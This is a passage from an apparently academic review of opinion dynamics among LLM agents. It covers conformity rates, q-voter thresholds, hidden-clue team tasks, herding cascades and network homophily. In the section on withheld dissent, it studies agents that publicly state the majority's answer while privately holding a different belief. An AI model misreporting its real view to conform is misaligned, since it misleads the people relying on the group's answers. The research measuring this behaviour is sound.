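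DeepSeek followed a single neighbour the most, but it hardly moved when a group argued in ordinary sentences. Claude and GPT-5.5 moved about a fifth of the way towards the group's position. Across sixteen models, a stronger pull towards the group predicted that six-agent discussions would end closer together, with a correlation of −0.70. Llama 3.1 70B had a group pull of −0.10, meaning it moved slightly away from the group. This isn't the q-voter's anticonformity, because the group disagreed with the agent from the start. With only two stances to choose from, an agent moving away from the group would have kept its own.

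*A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026), a simulation of vaccine opinions, suggests that agents do reject their peers' positions. Even with diverse prompts, which reduced the effect, 29.6% of responses moved further from the neighbours' views. But the figure would be the same if 59% of the movements were random and the rest followed the neighbours, because an opinion that moves at random will move away from the neighbours about half the time. Human evidence is mixed too. Starnini and colleagues note that some experiments have found backfire, but that tests of two likely causes, distance between opinions and dislike of the source, haven't found a reliable effect.

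Okawa's negative conformity estimates for the GPT-4.1 models would be more relevant, because they concern the whole visible group. Taken literally, they mean that a majority for one option makes these agents more likely to choose the other. Okawa describes the result only as weaker conformity, and the negative values seem at least as likely to be an artefact of the fitting as a sign that the agents reject the majority's position.

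The fit estimates conformity and preference together, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. If a group stays near m = 0.8 at a temperature of 1.2, Okawa's equation fits equally well with no conformity and a preference of 1.32, or with a total peer influence (λq) of −0.5 and a preference of 1.72. Okawa varied an added token bias to separate the two, but that bias also shifts the group's opinion, so the separation relies heavily on chance differences between small groups. The estimated preferences also varied more among the GPT models, as one would expect if the two estimates offset each other. The prompt may also contribute, since some models could take "Update your answer" as a request for a different answer.

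A direct test would prompt one of these models many times with lists in which all its peers chose the same option, covering each option, and many times with no list. The model would be rejecting its peers' position if it chose an option less often when they had all chosen it than when it saw no list.

### Friendly and unfriendly ties

*Physics of Agents* tests how agents respond when their prompts label some peers as sources they tend to disagree with. Each community had 32 agents on a network of friendly and unfriendly ties, with an average of 3.5 neighbours per agent in the random networks. In each of eight rounds, an agent read its neighbours' latest messages under two headings, one for sources it tends to agree with and one for sources it tends to disagree with. The program sampled the agent's vote five times, and the agent then wrote two sentences giving its position and a reason. All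 agents updated at once, and their prompts didn't include their previous votes.

The researchers ran about 10,000 communities, nearly all of them using one of four models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. The agents either chose between two answers to a mathematics problem or said whether they agreed with a political statement. For politics, their personas were short profiles based on real people. For mathematics, each agent had the worked solution to a different problem. The researchers kept only questions on which the agents' repeated answers varied a lot, so the results don't show how often peers would change a firmly held answer.

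The paper sorts the communities into five outcome types, treating an average opinion within 0.2 of zero as a split:

| Start | End | Outcome type |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | Persistent split |
| Split | Majority | Convergence |
| Majority | Same majority | Persistent majority |
| Majority | Split | Divergence |
| Majority | Opposite majority | Majority switch |

Divergence and majority switches reached 11% to 12% for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. In general, the agents' votes became more consistent over the rounds, and more communities reached consensus. On mathematics, majorities switched from incorrect to correct answers more often than the reverse. On politics, three of the four models drifted to the right.

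In most settings, the largest group of agents never changed sides, and the next largest group switched more than twice. Agents that only conform can also switch often if they update simultaneously, so frequent switching alone doesn't show anticonformity. For example, two agents with opposite stances who copy each other at the same moment will swap stances every round.

To measure the influence of each kind of tie, the researchers fitted a rule in which every neighbour's stance adds to or subtracts from the agent's tendency to choose that stance. The rule also includes the agent's own leaning, which they estimated from its persona and the question. In this table, a positive number means the neighbour pulls the agent toward its stance, and a negative number means it pushes the agent away.

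| Model | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

In six of the eight cases, unfriendly peers pulled the agent toward their stance, though less strongly than friends did. GPT-4o-mini on politics was the only clear case of repulsion, with unfriendly peers pushing the agent away about a sixth as strongly as friends pulled it closer. With those weights, the average tie favours agreement unless more than 86% of ties are unfriendly. The smallest estimates are less certain than the gap between friends and unfriendly peers, because the researchers fitted the rule to standardized inputs, which can distort sums of coefficients unless the coefficients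 are converted back to a per-neighbour scale.

LLM agents can stay divided for many rounds without rejecting their peers, although *Physics of Agents* argues that a stable split needs unfriendly ties to repel about as strongly as friendly ties attract. A weak pull between camps can be enough if friendships follow the division. For example, if a Llama agent answering a mathematics question has two friends in its own camp and two unfriendly peers in the other, its own camp has a net advantage of 2 × 1.94 − 2 × 0.36 = 3.16. With that advantage, an agent with no leaning of its own keeps its stance in 96% of updates.

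### How well the fitted ties predict

The researchers tested the fitted rule on new questions and new random networks. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the agents who switch and the agents who stay, so predicting that nobody will switch in the next round scores 50%. The ranges below cover the four models and both types of question.

| Prediction rule | One round ahead | Whole run from the starting stances |
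|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their stance | 50% | 53–65% |
| Only persona and question matter | 45–60% | 45–60% |
| Agents follow the community's average | 54–73% | 56–68% |
| Unfriendly peers push as hard as friends pull | 50–76% | 48–67% |
| Friendly and unfriendly ties have separate weights | 75–86% | 61–77% |

The low scores in the fourth row are strong evidence against treating an unfriendly peer's influence as the reverse of a friend's. But separate weights improve some predictions of whole runs only slightly. For Gemma and Llama on mathematics, they were less than half a point better than following the community's average, which ignores the network.

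The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini on types of network not used in the fit. The rule with separate weights gave the best predictions in 15 of 16 comparisons, with one-round accuracies of 85% to 98%. But the square and triangular grids had only friendly ties, so they don't test the estimate for unfriendly ones. The rule also predicted about 80% of next-round stances in a 64-agent community that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Over whole runs on mathematics in that community, following the average did slightly better, at 71% against 67%.

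### Whose consensus it is

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open models the same wrong answer from seven peers and measured how often each model switched from its earlier answer to theirs. They labelled the whole panel, rather than a single peer, as inside or outside the model's group. The groups were based on arbitrary colours, on whether the peers were AI systems or humans, or on model family.

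| Seven peers who agree on a wrong answer | Model adopts their answer |
|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% |
| Same group, average | 16.7% |
| Other group, average | 7.6% |
| Other group, arbitrary colours | 4.2% |
| Other group, humans | 11.8% |

Soffer and colleagues call the lower rates "out-group divergence", but the rates show that models followed their peers less often, not that they opposed them. A model that ignored its peers would score zero on this measure, and even the colour groups scored above zero. In terms of the threshold, the label lowers C. The experiment can't measure R because the peers never agreed with the model's own answer.

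A low C would still make a small amount of real anticonformity more important. If the same rates applied to a question with no correct answer, an unlabelled population with panels of seven would stay divided only if R exceeded 10%. With the other colour group's C of 4.2%, an R of about 3% would be enough.

The researchers also added an ally who gave the correct answer. An ally from the majority's own group broke the panel's unanimity but made almost no difference. This is further evidence against the unanimity rule, and it contrasts with the large effect of allies that Bellina and colleagues found. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally didn't, the model adopted the wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. That looks like rejection of a particular peer, since the model was less likely to keep the correct answer after hearing it from an outsider. But the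 outsider may also have made the model's own group more salient.

These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and the average differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. Peers' identities may therefore have much less influence on agents that reason before they answer.

### Agents told to disagree

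Prompts can easily make LLM agents hostile, but hostile agents don't necessarily become anticonformists. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agents with full partisan personas credited their own party with every positive trait and the other party with every negative one. Removing only the part of the persona that described feelings toward the parties brought the agents' own party feelings down to the level in a US survey of voters. Yang gave agents in two opposing communities a prompt that induced confirmation bias. The gap between the communities shrank to about half its original size without the prompt but grew by 2% to 9% with it, so the agents became stubborn but didn't move far apart.

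Unprompted agents have no measured rejection rate to put into the anticonformity formula, and zero is a reasonable starting assumption. Their threshold should be calculated from independence and the response curve. Describing some peers as unfriendly doesn't change this, because it mostly weakens those peers' influence.

The formula could apply to agents prompted to oppose whatever their panel says. (An agent told always to argue for B is a committed agent.) The threshold is the same whether the same agents always oppose their panel or agents do so at random, so the formula gives the largest share of permanent contrarians a population can contain and still move away from an even split. But it assumes that all other agents adopt their panel's position only when the panel is unanimous.

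If ordinary agents instead follow a response curve with slope S at an even split, and contrarians state the opposite of what an ordinary agent would, a share d of contrarians reduces the slope to (1 − 2d)S. A majority can form if this is above 1. These limits are new calculations for agents who don't see their own stance, except in the unanimity column:

| Panel size | Unanimity rule | Simple majority | Tanh curve with β = 1.9 |
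|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | 23% | 11% |
| 7 | 43% | 27% | 14% |

The q-voter formula could therefore greatly overestimate how many assigned contrarians a population can contain without staying divided. All three limits rise with panel size, so seeing the limit rise wouldn't show which rule the agents follow.

Real agents may not consistently follow an instruction to oppose their peers. Fadel and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents told to argue a perspective drifted toward the language model's own biases. If contrarians behaved like ordinary agents a quarter of the time, the limit for simple majorities in panels of seven would rise from 27% to 36%. Experimenters should therefore measure the contrarians' response curve separately, including how often they oppose a panel that shares the language model's preference.

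## Does the prediction survive when agents argue and an answer can be correct?

In the q-voter model, agents see only their peers' stances. Agents in a debate also give reasons and remember earlier rounds, their public answers may differ from their private ones, and one answer may be correct. The threshold calculation can handle these differences as long as an agent's chance of stating A still depends only on the share x of agents who state A.

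### A correct answer acts like a preference

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed the mathematics discussions from *Physics of Agents* and found that correct and wrong messages had about the same weight for all four models. The asymmetry between correct and wrong answers came from a constant lean in the agents, which a response curve can represent as a bias.

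Fukushima then ran the closest published test of a threshold in the number of peers an agent reads. Groups of 32 Llama 3.1 8B agents judged climate claims for eight rounds, and each agent read messages from only some of the others. Fukushima had first used 31,824 queries to measure how a single agent responds to messages. The response followed a logistic function, which is the tanh curve in other notation, but each message had less influence when the agent received more of them. By the fitted weights, ten unanimous messages have only about 1.2 times the influence of three. For this model, then, peer influence comes much closer to depending on the share of peers who hold a stance than to adding up across messages.

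The measurements implied that a wrong consensus could not survive if agents read fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources on average. This prediction failed. In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting split, and only 28% to 45% of the time when 24 of the 32 agents started out correct. When most agents started out wrong, reducing the average number of messages read from about ten to between three and four lowered the rate of wrong consensus from 98% to 75%.

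The prediction failed because Fukushima had measured the lean on other claims. The average lean of an agent with an empty inbox corresponds to answering correctly about 72% of the time on those claims, but only 54% to 63% of the time on the claims in the experiment. Messages affirming a claim also had about 1.4 times the weight of messages denying it, and the false claims were worded as affirmations. When Fukushima reworded them to deny the same falsehoods, the groups affirmed the new versions too, and so ended up correct.

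The same message weights reproduced the outcomes when combined with each claim's own lean. Fukushima then repeated the procedure with a second model, Qwen3 8B, using new measurements of its single-agent responses. These measurements predicted the right kind of outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of claim and reading limit. In the eleven cases where the starting split decided the winner, the predicted dividing line was off by 0.04 on average. This is good evidence that measuring single agents first still works when agents exchange written messages and when an answer can be correct. The results aren't evidence for the unanimity rule, and the method requires measuring the response curve again for every claim.

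### What reasons add to a bare stance

Agents can come to agree because they share a prior opinion, copy each other or find an argument persuasive. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer multiple-choice questions. To separate the three causes, they had each agent answer the disputed questions again under three conditions: after seeing nothing new, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing those answers with reasons.

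In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing any peer's answer. Among the rest, 29% switched to a peer's answer after seeing bare answers, and another 15% switched only when they saw reasons. Those extra switches corrected 146 wrong answers and replaced 166 correct answers with wrong ones. Across all questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether agents read their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone.

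A peer's reasons can still change how strongly an agent responds. Hao and colleagues selected cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reason and 87% of the time when the peer gave a plausible one. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 20% and 37%. An experimenter can include this effect in a response curve by measuring the curve with the kind of message the agents will read.

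GPT-4o appears to respond more to a majority among its peers than to unanimity. With four constructed peers, it was right 5.6% of the time when none of them was correct, 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. The first correct peer broke the wrong side's unanimity and added about 8 percentage points, while the second broke its majority and added 47.

Agents sometimes change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. These changes act somewhat like independence in the q-voter model, and their rate depends on the instruction. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt told it to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. An independent agent choosing between two stances keeps its old one half the time, so these rates would correspond to an independence probability p of about 0.18 and 0.33. The q-voter threshold for panels of four,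 0.27, lies between these values, so on a two-stance question one sentence in the prompt could determine whether a population following the unanimity rule agrees. The comparison is rough because agents don't reconsider at random. In the main experiment, reconsidering corrected 727 answers and made 452 correct answers wrong.

### When agents withhold their dissent

The closest study to combine a panel of q peers with logs of LLM conversations is by Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. Their model gives each agent a private belief and a public statement, and peers see only the statement. It has four behaviours:

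- **Withholding.** If most of the q statements an agent reads contradict its belief, it states the majority's answer with probability c.
- **Internalization.** An agent that withholds its belief adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a.
- **Reconsideration.** An agent that states its own belief reconsiders it with probability ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree.
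- **Correction.** Reconsideration leads to the correct answer with probability r.

Suppose almost everyone is wrong. A correct agent then faces a wrong majority and gives up its belief through conformity with probability ca. If it speaks up instead, it may talk itself out of the correct answer, at a rate of ρ(1 − r), but its statement also brings others over at a rate of ρr. The net gain from speaking up is (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1). The correct minority grows if this exceeds ca, so the critical withholding rate is

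c* = γ/(γ + a).

With ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 40% of the time, then for every 100 correct agents, 20 are lost to conformity and 36 are gained through correction. If they withhold 70% of the time, 35 are lost and 18 are gained, so the wrong consensus holds. Raising a to 0.9 lowers c* to 0.40.

The paper says that the threshold needs a local majority of at least three peers. With only one peer, conformity amounts to the voter model's plain copying, which favours neither answer. With three peers, an agent needs to see two correct statements at once before conformity favours the truth, which almost never happens when correct agents are rare. (By the paper's own rule for ties, under which an agent facing a split panel states its belief, two peers would already give the same c*.)

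The panel size q doesn't appear in c* because the model makes reconsideration proportional to the share of dissent in what an agent reads. In a larger panel, more agents see a lone correct statement, but it makes up a smaller share of what each of them reads, so the two effects cancel. In the original q-voter model, a lone dissenter disturbs a panel of any size equally, which is why consensus there is stable only below a noise level of 1/q. If any visible dissent triggered reconsideration with the full probability ρ, the example's c* would be 0.81 with three peers and 0.88 with five. In Mansuri and colleagues' logs, reconsideration grew in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings, so the absence of q is more an assumption than a finding. Even in their model, a larger q slightly lowers the withholding rate at which a mostly wrong state first becomes stable.

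This threshold also differs from the q-voter one because it concerns escape from a wrong consensus. If neither answer is correct, r is 1/2 and c* is zero. In that case, with three peers, an even split is unstable at any withholding rate above zero. The model assumes local majority rule and has no noise that could keep a population divided.

### Nine models and a hidden clue

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine LLMs in teams of five that chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate by three findings to one. Some agents held enough private findings to see that the other candidate was stronger, while the rest held too few and began with the wrong answer. In each of three rounds, every agent stated a public choice, could disclose one finding, and gave its private choice in response to a separate prompt.

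Agents were told to be honest, told to value cohesion, or told nothing about agreement. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, teams gained less accuracy from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded c*. The same pattern held on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, MuSiQue, reconsideration did more harm than good, so c* was always zero, but teams still gained a little accuracy.

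The best causal evidence comes from a follow-up with four models and predictions recorded in advance. When the program replaced public answers with the visible majority (c = 1), the gain nearly vanished. When it replaced them with the agents' private answers (c = 0), the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so using the private answers revealed little dissent.

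Models that reason before answering withheld less but stayed above the threshold under every instruction. Their private answers tended to move with their public ones, so a was high and c* was low. Turning reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested. This may be partly a product of the task. In most of the rounds that counted as withholding, the evidence visible to a reasoning model favoured the majority, and the model's private answer had moved as well. An agent that reasons well from a misleading briefing will reach the wrong answer honestly, so "withholding" seems too strong a word.

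The model also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. Teams recovered when a hidden finding came to light, which none of the four behaviours represents. The share x is not enough to describe this process, because two teams with the same split of answers will respond differently if only one can see the decisive clue, and the clue stays visible afterwards. Private beliefs are a further variable, because they can change differently from the stated answers that x describes.

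### Averaging, and the pull of a shared opinion

Other researchers have fitted older models in which an opinion is a number on a scale. In the DeGroot model, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its own and its peers' current opinions. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a constant pull toward the agent's initial opinion. Averaging has no threshold like the q-voter model's. Two equal camps meet in the middle, which a model with only two stances can't represent.

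Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted such models to conversations among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On new runs, both classical models usually predicted the average opinion poorly. Adding a pull on all agents toward the same opinion cut the error by up to 88%. Adding stubbornness and a preference for like-minded peers improved predictions little. In several cases, a version with no social influence predicted best.

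For Llama on gun control, the fitted weight was 0.29 for the shared opinion and 0.004 for neighbours. Agents with those weights move halfway to their final opinion in about two steps, whatever their neighbours post. The pull toward the shared opinion may partly reflect how the program scored the posts, but it looks much like the preference-driven agreement on De Nobili's grid. A response curve can represent it as a large bias and a weak majority force.

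In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. Peers mattered more than they did in Probine and colleagues' study. In the Friedkin-Johnsen fits, the agents put 82% to 98% of the weight on current opinions and the rest on their initial ones. The DeGroot model fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly and Mistral Large badly. These are weak tests, because the DeGroot fit has 20 free weights for 95 observed opinions, and He and colleagues judged it on the same conversations they fitted it to. The difference from Probine and colleagues is still plausible, since a model has no stored opinion about Noah.

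Agents can also share a habit of agreeing. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, found that debating agents more readily accepted opinions favouring the statement under discussion. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) reports nearly the same acceptance rates for a statement and its negation, so the agents drifted toward agreement whichever version they discussed. That fits Fukushima's result with reworded claims. Cau and Pansanella describe the process as persuasion rather than blind conformity, but fallacies often persuaded the agents, so agreement reached through argument isn't necessarily better founded than agreement reached by copying.

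### Memory and cascades

LLM agents can respond less to their peers as a discussion continues, whereas a fixed response curve assumes that the same peers have the same effect in every round. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) studied five-round dialogues between two agents. For one model, DolphinMixtral, the fitted influence of the other agent fell by about 96% after the first round, and it faded quickly in the other two models as well. After that, the models' own biases mostly drove their opinions. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that agents who knew their past opinions tried to stay consistent with them. A threshold computed from first-round responses could therefore predict agreement in a population whose agents stop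 influencing one another before they agree.

Memory can also be stored in the environment. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Agents from 13 models acted one after another. Each picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For every model, they ran eight separate populations of 720 agents with each song's existing number of recommendations shown beside randomly ordered titles, eight more with titles ranked by count, and one larger population without counts.

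The counts shifted recommendations away from what agents chose independently, and different songs won in different populations. With ranked titles, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. Non-reasoning models diverged from independent choices two to three times as far as reasoning models. In the original human experiment, popularity moved back toward independent appeal in 15 of 16 populations, but the LLM populations showed no consistent correction. The humans listened to real songs and chose how many to sample, so the comparison is only approximate.

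The threshold calculation partly applies to cascades. Suppose there are two options and each agent responds to each option's share of all past recommendations. An even split is still unstable if the response curve's slope at that point, S, is above 1. But agents never revise their recommendations, so each new one changes the share less than the last. After n recommendations, a small lead has grown or shrunk in proportion to n^(S − 1). Between the 30th and the 720th recommendation, a lead less than doubles when S is 1.2 and only halves when S is 0.8. If agents kept revising their stances, the same lead would double in about four rounds at S = 1.2. A cascade that is slowly correcting itself can therefore look permanent in a population of this size.

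### Who argues with whom

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) show how network structure can make the overall share misleading. They placed 100 agents on networks with different levels of homophily, the tendency of like-minded agents to be connected. Pairs of neighbours debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Each agent's opinion on a seven-point scale moved one step toward or away from its opponent's, or stayed the same.

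When agents started in equal camps at the two extremes, Llama 3.2 3B agents moved toward agreement with the statement unless the camps were completely separate. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly moved in 100 rounds of argument on any network. When the prompt also gave the opinions of all an agent's neighbours, Gemma agents began to change sides, mostly when those neighbours supported the change. The neighbours' stances evidently influenced Gemma agents in a way that one opponent's arguments did not, which suggests copying.

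Even then, the result depended on who was connected to whom. When 10% of the Gemma agents began on the agreeing side and every debate was between members of opposite camps, that minority grew substantially. When there was somewhat more contact within each camp, the other side kept about 90% of the population. The starting share was the same in both cases, so a prediction for such a network would have to be based on the opinions that each camp's members see.
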